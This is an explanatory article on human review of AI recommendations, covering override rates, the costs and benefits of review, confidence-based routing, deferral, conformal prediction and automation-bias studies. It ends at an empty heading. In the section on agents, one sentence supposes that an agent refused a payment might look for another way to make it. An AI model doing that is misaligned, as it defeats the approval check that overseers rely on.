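# Human review of AI decisions: when to override a recommendation and how to tell that the model is wrong

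## What human review of an AI recommendation involves

In human review of AI decisions, a computer model recommends what to do in a particular case, and a person, the reviewer, sees the recommendation and can decide differently. Lenders, hospitals, courts, child-welfare offices and online shops use this arrangement. The recommendation may be a score, a choice, a price or a written judgement. An override is a decision by the reviewer that differs from the recommendation.

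### From application to decision

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, decides on loans. A business owner applies through an app, a website or a branch, and a customer officer collects financial statements and personal details. The lender's AI adds data from the central bank's credit registry, from outside vendors and from the applicant's earlier dealings with the company, more than 20,000 variables in all. It then produces a report that recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the report, meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Some of what officers learn is hard to put into a model, such as one officer's note that an applicant's son was willing to share the interest payments.

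From 2021 to mid-2023, the company let the AI decide without officers. A regulatory cap on interest rates limited how much more the company could charge high-risk applicants, and the AI came to refuse so many applicants that it held back the company's growth. Officers joined after that, and the AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans they approved in 2024.

A recommendation to approve or refuse usually depends on a threshold, the score or probability at which the decision changes. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, calls this a cut-off score in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), an examination manual with text from 2007. A bank lends to applicants who score at or above the cut-off and refuses the rest. Some banks also set a range of scores within which a person takes a further look.

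Two kinds of error remain at any threshold. A false positive is when the model detects something that is absent, and a false negative is when it misses something that is present. If the model is designed to identify borrowers who will repay, a false positive is an approved borrower who defaults and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. The labels swap if the model is designed to identify defaulters, so anyone reading an error rate has to know which outcome is defined as positive.

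The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default loses 9,000. Lending then breaks even at a 90% chance of repayment, and an applicant at 95% is worth approving because the expected gain is 500. This works only if the 95% is accurate. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the rate of success, so that about 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are right. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which the standard chart predicts that 1 borrower in 20 will go bad, while the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The real chance of repayment is then 75%, and the loan has an expected loss of 1,500 instead of a gain of 500. The score may still rank borrowers in the right order, so a bank can miss the fault until it compares predictions with outcomes.

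### The four possible results

A reviewer can accept or reject a recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven medical data sets that can be used to tally all four. In each data set, clinicians made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then gave a final answer. The table shows two of the seven. In one, radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI, and in the other, endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with a real one.

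| Result | Effect of the review | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation accepted | None: the decision was already right | 993 | 7,291 |
| Right recommendation rejected | Error introduced | 249 | 424 |
| Wrong recommendation accepted | None: the error passes | 103 | 1,666 |
| Wrong recommendation rejected | Error corrected | 203 | 1,199 |

An accepted recommendation leads to the same decision with or without a reviewer. The whole effect of the review therefore comes from the rejections:

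change in accuracy = (errors corrected − errors introduced) ÷ all decisions

For the knee scans this is (203 − 249) ÷ 1,548, a loss of 3 percentage points compared with the AI alone, from 80.2% to 77.3%. For the colorectal clips it is (1,199 − 424) ÷ 10,580, a gain of 7.3 points, from 72.9% to 80.2%. (These were yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer always yields the right one. A reviewer who rejects a wrong price can still replace it with another wrong price.)

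The radiologists caught more of the AI's errors, rejecting 66% of its wrong answers against 42% for the endoscopists. But they also rejected 20% of its right answers, while the endoscopists rejected only 5%, and right answers were far more numerous. An AI that is right 80% of the time gives four right recommendations for every wrong one, so a reviewer has to be four times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one to break even. The radiologists were only 3.3 times as likely. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the required ratio is 19. As the model improves, review gets harder to justify on accuracy alone, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

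*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in lending with an algorithm that was already highly accurate. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that decisions improved because evaluators corrected specific mistakes in a fairly small set of cases, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Counting errors is enough only when they all do about the same harm. At the Zhejiang lender, the officers' terms earned more than the AI's would have on 52% of loans, yet their changes reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, because the bad deviations were much larger than the good ones. Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned, and for loans that the AI wanted to refuse, they calculated as if the company had lent on the AI's suggested terms anyway. The average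 therefore mostly reflects how officers changed the size and price of loans. It is weak evidence on whether officers were right to approve applicants the AI wanted to refuse, and it excludes applicants whom officers turned away, because the data cover only approved loans.

### Before the decision, after it, and on appeal

A reviewer can correct an error only if the arrangement gives them the chance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts arrangements by what happens when the person does nothing. If no decision can take effect without the person, the person is a gate, also called a human in the loop. Examples include the Zhejiang loan officer and the senior engineers at Amazon who reportedly have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A sign-off that has become pure routine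 still counts as a gate, so the position alone does not ensure meaningful review. Baum and Laux add that the person also needs the information, ability and authority to use that position.

In monitoring, the decision goes ahead by default, and a person can step in to stop or redirect the process. Someone watching a live dashboard may catch a bad decision in time, but someone who reads the logs once a week can change only future decisions, by adjusting the model or its threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the review of overall performance as another separate role, in which reviewers can handle large volumes of decisions but detect harm to individuals late.

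An appeal reopens a single decision because the person affected objects to it. The reviewer may have evidence that nobody had the first time, such as a corrected credit record. Refused applicants have a reason to appeal, but borrowers who received loans they cannot repay seldom do, so appeals reveal mistaken refusals (false negatives) and miss most mistaken approvals (false positives). A low rate of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that the original decisions were sound.

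The distinction also matters in European law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which lawyers widely read as requiring a gate. Baum and Laux argue that the human oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the switch. The boundary between a recommendation and a decision is not firm, since the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

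### Person alone, AI alone, both together

Showing that review works requires measuring how well the person does alone, the AI does alone, and the two do together on comparable cases. Leaving one out can reverse the conclusion. The radiologists in the table were right 76.3% of the time alone and 77.3% with the AI. A hospital that compared only those two figures would report a success, although the AI alone was right 80.2% of the time.

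Other studies compare people with algorithms but don't test the two working together. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment on car loans in which profits were 10.2% higher and default rates 6.8% lower when an algorithm did the underwriting than when people did. This helps a lender choose between the two, but it doesn't show whether an underwriter who reviewed the algorithm's output would have improved the results.

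*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence with all three measurements. It covers 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each of which is one comparison converted to a common scale. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the evidence concerns review in the sense used here.

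Their scale is Hedges' g. It is the pair's average score minus the average score of whichever did better alone, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. A small adjustment corrects for bias in small samples. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means the pair did worse. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 puts the pair 2.3 points below the better of the two.

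Overall, human-AI pairs performed worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a small effect by convention. The pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = +0.64). On average, the AI helped the people, but the organisation would have scored higher by leaving each task to whichever was better at it.

The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, with g = +0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it, with g = −0.54. One experiment in the collection shows the contrast neatly, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

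| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made equally many mistakes in both tasks, but the participants were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in one task than in the other. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the machine's. The medical data fit this hypothesis. In four of Campagner and colleagues' seven data sets, clinicians working with the AI failed to beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Weak reviewers can follow a wrong recommendation despite having information that shows it is wrong (automation bias) or reject recommendations that are better than their own judgement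 (algorithm aversion).

The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular organisation, because 97.7% of the variation between results reflects something other than sampling error, and the experiments covered whatever tasks researchers chose to study. Many experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology or bail, a person who lowers average performance may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. A later re-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) tentatively links better results to telling participants the right answer after each case.

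The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before any of the current models, and most did not involve generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The size of that shortfall is uncertain, because it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. Its direction matches the earlier result, although the two analyses draw on almost entirely different studies.

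## Choosing which recommendations a person should check

Routing is the rule for which recommendations go to a reviewer and which pass unchecked. It matters because reviewers cost money and introduce errors as well as correcting them. If an organisation knows roughly how often its model and its reviewers are wrong, it can work out which cases are worth checking.

### The value of checking one case

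Let q be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability s, which avoids a loss of L. Review therefore gains q·s·L on average from corrections. The recommendation is right with probability 1 − q, and then the reviewer wrongly overrules it with probability f, at a loss of M. That takes away (1 − q)·f·M on average. The check itself costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time. Review is worthwhile when

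q·s·L − (1 − q)·f·M > c

Suppose L and M are both $10,000, the reviewer corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and overrules 4% of right ones, and a check costs $40.

| Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Gain from corrections | Loss from new errors | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 | $380 | $40 | −$120 |
| 25% | $1,500 | $300 | $40 | +$1,160 |

Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even point:

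q = (c + f·M) ÷ (s·L + f·M) = 440 ÷ 6,400 = 6.9%

The reviewer's mistakes account for most of the break-even point, which would only fall to 6.25% if review were free. When the model's error rate is below 6.25%, checking makes decisions less accurate. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer checks 1,000 of its recommendations, the reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors and introduces 38 new ones. Accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.2%, at a cost of $40,000.

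The break-even point depends heavily on the reviewer. With the same dollar figures, review by the radiologists in the previous section would pay for itself only where the AI had at least a 24% chance of being wrong. For the endoscopists, who rejected far fewer correct AI answers, the break-even point is about 12%.

An organisation should measure s and f on the cases that reach its reviewers. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors overall may correct a smaller share of those in the review queue. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit to deploy, also notes that routing sends reviewers a non-random set of cases, so their success rate can change whenever the routing rule changes.

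### An experiment in checking everything

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people can change any recommendation. Their 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. They chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, and the other could adjust it first.

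Letting participants adjust the model's estimates raised the share of choices in the model's favour from 66% to 73%. It also made their predictions worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4 for the group that could not adjust. Those who could adjust changed 63% of the estimates, but they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts. They were still more confident in their predictions than the other group (48 against 41 on a scale of 100).

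The loss of accuracy is small, and the figure covers adjustments to both the model's estimates and the other person's. The participants were also amateurs who saw the same nine facts as the model and never learned the right answers, so they had little basis for telling a bad estimate from a good one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who have only the model's information than about experts who know something the model does not.

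In other settings, if being able to adjust a model's recommendations persuades people to use a model that is much better than their own judgement, the gain from the extra uptake may exceed the harm from their adjustments. There was no such gain here because the two sources of advice were designed to be equally accurate.

### Stakes, reversibility and fixable errors

Sending every high-stakes case to a person can increase losses, because higher stakes usually raise both L and M. If a recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, reviewing it loses $120 when $10,000 is at stake and $8,040 when $1,000,000 is at stake. The reviewer still introduces more errors than they correct, and each error costs more.

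Stakes are a better guide when one kind of error costs much more than the other. The lender from the previous section earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default. With the same reviewer and a cost of 40 per check, a recommended approval has an L of 9,000 and an M of 1,000, so a check pays once the chance of default exceeds 1.5%. For a recommended refusal, L is 1,000 and M is 9,000, so a check pays only if the applicant has at least a 42% chance of repaying. A rule based on loan size alone would treat the two recommendations alike.

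L also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. Checking a price beforehand saves at most one night's losses if the shop can correct it the next morning, but once a patient has taken the wrong drug, a later correction may prevent none of the harm. Organisations can therefore let reversible decisions through and review them afterwards, provided the review happens and the correction reaches the person affected.

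Reviewing an answer that is probably wrong does little good if the reviewer can't fix it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which of 720 AI-style answers to questions about finance and science to review. Half the answers contained planted errors, and only 144 could be reviewed. The first method ranked answers only by how likely they were to be wrong. The second multiplied that likelihood by how easily someone could fix the error and how much the error mattered. Almost all the answers selected by each method were wrong, but the first method's selection included about 43 errors that could be fixed with the available evidence, and the second's included about 102.

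The second queue left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, because those errors were hard to repair, and the errors it missed were more serious overall. Park and colleagues used fixed rules, rather than human reviewers, to decide which errors counted as repairable. Their formula doesn't account for right answers that a reviewer makes wrong. With a limited budget, the rule in this section suggests ranking cases by (q·s·L − (1 − q)·f·M) ÷ c, the net gain per dollar of review.

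### Confidence thresholds

The stakes of a decision don't indicate which recommendations are likely to be wrong. To find those, many systems send a case to a reviewer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given the penalties for an error and for declining.

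Coverage is the share of cases that pass without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) computes the curve by moving the threshold from 0 to 1 and recording both numbers at each step.

Suppose that a model makes 90 errors in 1,000 recommendations:

- 50 errors among 150 cases with confidence below 80%
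- 20 errors among 150 cases between 80% and 90%
- 10 errors among 200 cases between 90% and 95%
- 10 errors among 500 cases at 95% or more

The table gives the points on the curve. The last column adds the reviewer from the worked example, who corrects 60% of errors and overrules 4% of right recommendations.

| Which cases the reviewer checks | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors left after review |
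|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.0% | 90 |
| Confidence below 80% | 85% | 4.7% | 64 |
| Confidence below 90% | 70% | 2.9% | 57 |
| Confidence below 95% | 50% | 2.0% | 59 |
| All | 0% | – | 72 |

Total errors are lowest at a threshold of 90%, because the next 200 cases have an error rate of 5%, below the reviewer's break-even point. Selective risk keeps falling as the threshold rises, so a team that watched only that column would send too many cases to review.

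A team that has no figures for its reviewers can use a formula from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026):

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

Here t is the lowest accuracy at which an unreviewed answer is worth having. With t at 90%, the four thresholds that let some cases pass score 0.010, 0.045, 0.050 and 0.040, so the formula also gives a threshold of 90%. The result depends on t, and someone still has to choose t by weighing the harm from errors against the effort of review.

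How much review a model needs depends on whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% for the AI and its reviewers together, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

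Their calculation is an average of two success rates:

reliability = coverage × accuracy of passed cases + (1 − coverage) × success rate on reviewed cases

The last term can be measured or assumed, and the audit figures rest on an assumption about how well human reviewers do. Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still meet its target, so that the organisation can check whether its reviewers reach it. They also choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it.

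A better confidence signal can help a lot on one task and little on another. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small language model, Qwen-7B, checked its own answers to the multiple-choice test ARC-Challenge. When it answered the 80% of questions on which it was most confident, this self-check cut its error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%, compared with a simpler score based on how likely the model found its answer. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple score did better. A threshold that works for one kind of case therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it for another. (Whether a model's stated confidence deserves trust is the subject of a later section.)

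### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the person's accuracy. An AI that is 90% sure should still hand a case to an expert who gets such cases right 97% of the time, and an AI that is only 60% sure should keep a case if the expert gets such cases right half the time. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a model to compare the AI's likely accuracy with the person's and hand over the cases where the person is likely to do better. If any error costs $10,000 and the expert's time costs $40 per case, handing over a case is worthwhile when the expert is at least 0.4 percentage points more likely to be right.

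*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes how the method developed. Early systems estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately and gave each case to the one with the higher estimate. Later systems trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier could concentrate on cases where the expert was weak. In the experiment from the previous section, people beat the AI at classifying birds but not at spotting fake hotel reviews. A good deferral rule would send the birds to people and leave most of the reviews to the AI.

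The training data for a deferral rule must show how the expert decides, which many organisations have never recorded. Much of the research also assumes that the expert in training is the one who will later receive the cases. If a hospital trains the rule on its senior radiologists and then staffs the night shift with trainees, the rule will hand over the wrong scans. Even the same person can improve, tire or change habits, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. A deferral rule also can't help with cases that both the model and the expert would get wrong.

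Another approach leaves every decision with the person and designs the algorithm around how people use its advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), participants each made 25 simulated hiring decisions with randomly assigned recommendation algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only where they were unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without advice and better than the best algorithm on its own. The design also allows the algorithm to make no recommendation where people probably know better, so that they have to think for themselves.

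### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. A team runs the model on past cases with known answers and records the probability the model gave each right answer. With 999 past cases and a target of including the right answer 90% of the time, the team ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 900th as the cut-off. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least that high.

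Suppose the cut-off is 30%. If the model gives 85% to approving a loan and 15% to refusing it, the set contains only approval and the recommendation goes through without review. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, both answers stay in the set and the case goes to a reviewer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to send cases to several experts without training a deferral model.

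If new cases resemble the past ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. But the recommendations that pass can be wrong more than 10% of the time. In a yes-or-no decision, a set that includes both answers always contains the right one, so all the misses are among the other cases. If 600 of 1,000 cases have a single plausible answer and the other 400 have two, the 90% target allows 100 misses, all among the 600. Nearly 17% of the recommendations that pass could then be wrong.

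An organisation that wants to limit errors among passed cases has to set the cut-off for that purpose. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats the central problem as answering as many cases as possible while meeting a limit on risk. Neither version protects against a change in the cases. A model can assign 99% probability to the wrong answer on a new kind of fraud, and the prediction set will then contain only that answer.

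### Random samples

Confidence thresholds, deferral models and conformal sets all depend on the model's scores, so an error with a very high score tends to pass all of them. In the table above, ten errors have a confidence of 95% or more, and no sensible threshold would send them to a reviewer. A random sample of the passed cases can find such errors because selection does not depend on the score. Appeals and later losses reveal only some of them.

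Checking a sample corrects few errors. If the reviewer looks at 10% of those 500 confident cases, the sample will contain one error on average and has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. The main benefit is an estimate of how often passed recommendations are wrong, which the organisation can use to judge whether its threshold is in the right place. As an approximation, if n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. After 50 cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, and it takes about 300 to bring that limit down to 1%.

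The estimate also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If 2% of passed recommendations are wrong, the reviewer from the worked example would reject about 5% of the sample, and most of the rejected recommendations would be right. The disputed cases have to be settled, through a second opinion or by waiting for the outcome, before the rejection rate can be used to estimate the error rate.

Utah has published figures on how many cases a model's own routing can miss. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run a pilot there in which an AI handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians reviewed both groups. They wanted more information in 9% of the cases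 the AI would have renewed, and they considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

Out of 100 requests, then, the AI escalated about 19 that physicians thought needed a closer look and missed about 6, so it caught roughly three-quarters of them. The state could see the missed cases only because a physician was checking every request. The pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

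### Utah's schedule for acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne. The pilot combines several of these routing methods. The AI can choose only from eight topical medicines, which keeps the stakes low, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that cases outside its criteria go to a physician. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how review then loosens in stages. Utah's prescription renewal pilot has a similar schedule, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

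| Stage | New acne prescriptions | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 in each drug class |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 400 patients, every week | Next 1,000 |
| Physician reviews a sample | At least 10%, every month | About 10%, at random |

The early stages require the most checking and produce the most information. Nobody yet knows q for real patients, so a physician checks every case, even though the rule alone would not justify many of these checks. In the second stage, a patient may already have used the cream by the time a physician finds a bad prescription. This risk is easier to accept for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, than for heart medicine.

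Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that after the 100th patient, the AI can move on only if its prescriptions have matched the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. It must also have missed no "hard stops", the cases it has to pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug.

Meeting these conditions on 100 patients is weaker evidence than it sounds. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The strength of the evidence on hard stops depends on how many of the patients have one. If only ten of the first 100 do and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of hard stops in the long run. Testing the AI on cases with known hard stops would show how reliably it catches them sooner than waiting for more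 patients.

The final sample will give a fair estimate of the error rate only if it is random. A physician who picks odd-looking cases will find more errors per hour but can't estimate how common errors are among the rest. It also matters who reviews the cases. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews in the acne pilot, according to HealthDay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

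### Agents that take many actions

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching, reading files, drafting messages and making payments. If a task takes 300 actions and a person has to approve each one at a cost of $2, approval costs $600. A reviewer who wrongly stops 4% of correct actions will also interrupt the work about 12 times. Most of these checks prevent almost no harm, because the agent can repeat a bad search for a few cents. People who get constant requests are also more likely to approve them without looking.

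The result is different for a $10,000 payment that nobody can recover. If the payment has a 1% chance of being wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, checking it saves $60 on average. Wrongly stopping a good payment might cost only $20 in delay, so the expected loss from that mistake is less than a dollar. After subtracting that loss and the $2 cost of the check, the organisation gains about $57 on average. Only the payment is worth a person's attention, even if the search is just as likely to be wrong.

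Approval should therefore depend on what an action can do: spend money, delete data, publish something, change who has access or send information outside the organisation. It should also depend on what actions can do in combination. An agent limited to $1,000 per payment can still make 50 payments of $200, so the running total needs a limit too. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file. Something other than the agent should apply the approval rule, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge the consequences of its actions.

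An average success rate counts every failure equally, so Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation set a separate limit on the chance of a severe event. They also explain that approval during a task is harder to test than review at the end. After the agent finishes, a team can try many thresholds on the same saved results. But an approval during the task changes what the agent does next, so the team has to run or simulate the task again under each rule. The team can't learn from old logs what the agent would have done after a refusal, such as looking for another way to make the same payment.

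## Why reviewers approve wrong recommendations and reject right ones

Reviewers approve some of the wrong recommendations routed to them and reject some of the right ones. Some remedies for one of these errors make the other worse.

### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing the wrong drug because the software suggested it, and an error of omission by missing a dangerous drug interaction because the software raised no alarm. Most experiments show people a recommendation and count how many follow it, so they measure only errors of commission. Errors of omission matter wherever routing is used, because a reviewer can come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a case is fine.

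Qazi and colleagues tested errors of commission in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The physicians who faced planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

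These averages cover all six cases, so the gap on the three with planted errors was probably about twice as large. The gap shows how much the quality of the advice matters, even to trained physicians. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse bad advice is than none. Some physicians who gave a wrong answer after bad advice would have been wrong on their own, and they add to the gap because good advice would have corrected them.

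*Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included that missing comparison. Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted 9,593 puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot, which gave the right answer on some puzzles and confidently gave the tempting wrong one on others.

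In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice left people worse off than no advice. Participants opened the chatbot on only about half the puzzles, but when they did, they accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

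In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, and were no more suspicious of right ones. The last column of the table uses the break-even rule from the first section to give the AI accuracy above which such a reviewer would introduce more errors than they correct, even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one.

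| Participants who consulted the chatbot | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Review lowers accuracy if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 73% of the time |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 62% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 84% |

The experiment combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell their effects apart. Immediate feedback is also rare at work. A loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

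### What a puzzle can show about professional review

A reasoning puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, so a participant who accepted "10 cents" could have found the mistake with a line of arithmetic. The experiments show that people often don't check even when they can, and that motivation and feedback change how often they do.

These experiments can't show how often a loan officer or a radiologist would do the same. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people already found tempting, and it was wrong far more often than any system an employer would keep using. Participants had no professional duty, no patient or customer in front of them and no facts the AI lacked. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports that Shaw himself describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon and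 not a full map of how people use AI.

Professionals sometimes abandon a correct judgement after wrong AI advice, at rates that differ between studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

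*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

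Skill and training may partly explain why some people are less likely to accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice, and could then change their answer. When the image was clear enough to check the advice, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to an AI's wrong answer, compared with 18% for the public. The cadets had more training with AI, but they had also done better in the practice rounds and took the test three years after the public did, so the study doesn't establish that training caused the difference. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, participants were still prone to error after 20 hours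 of AI training.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in a real clinic, where researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. But the researchers didn't plant errors in the assessments, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a bad one.

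### Why reviewers stop checking

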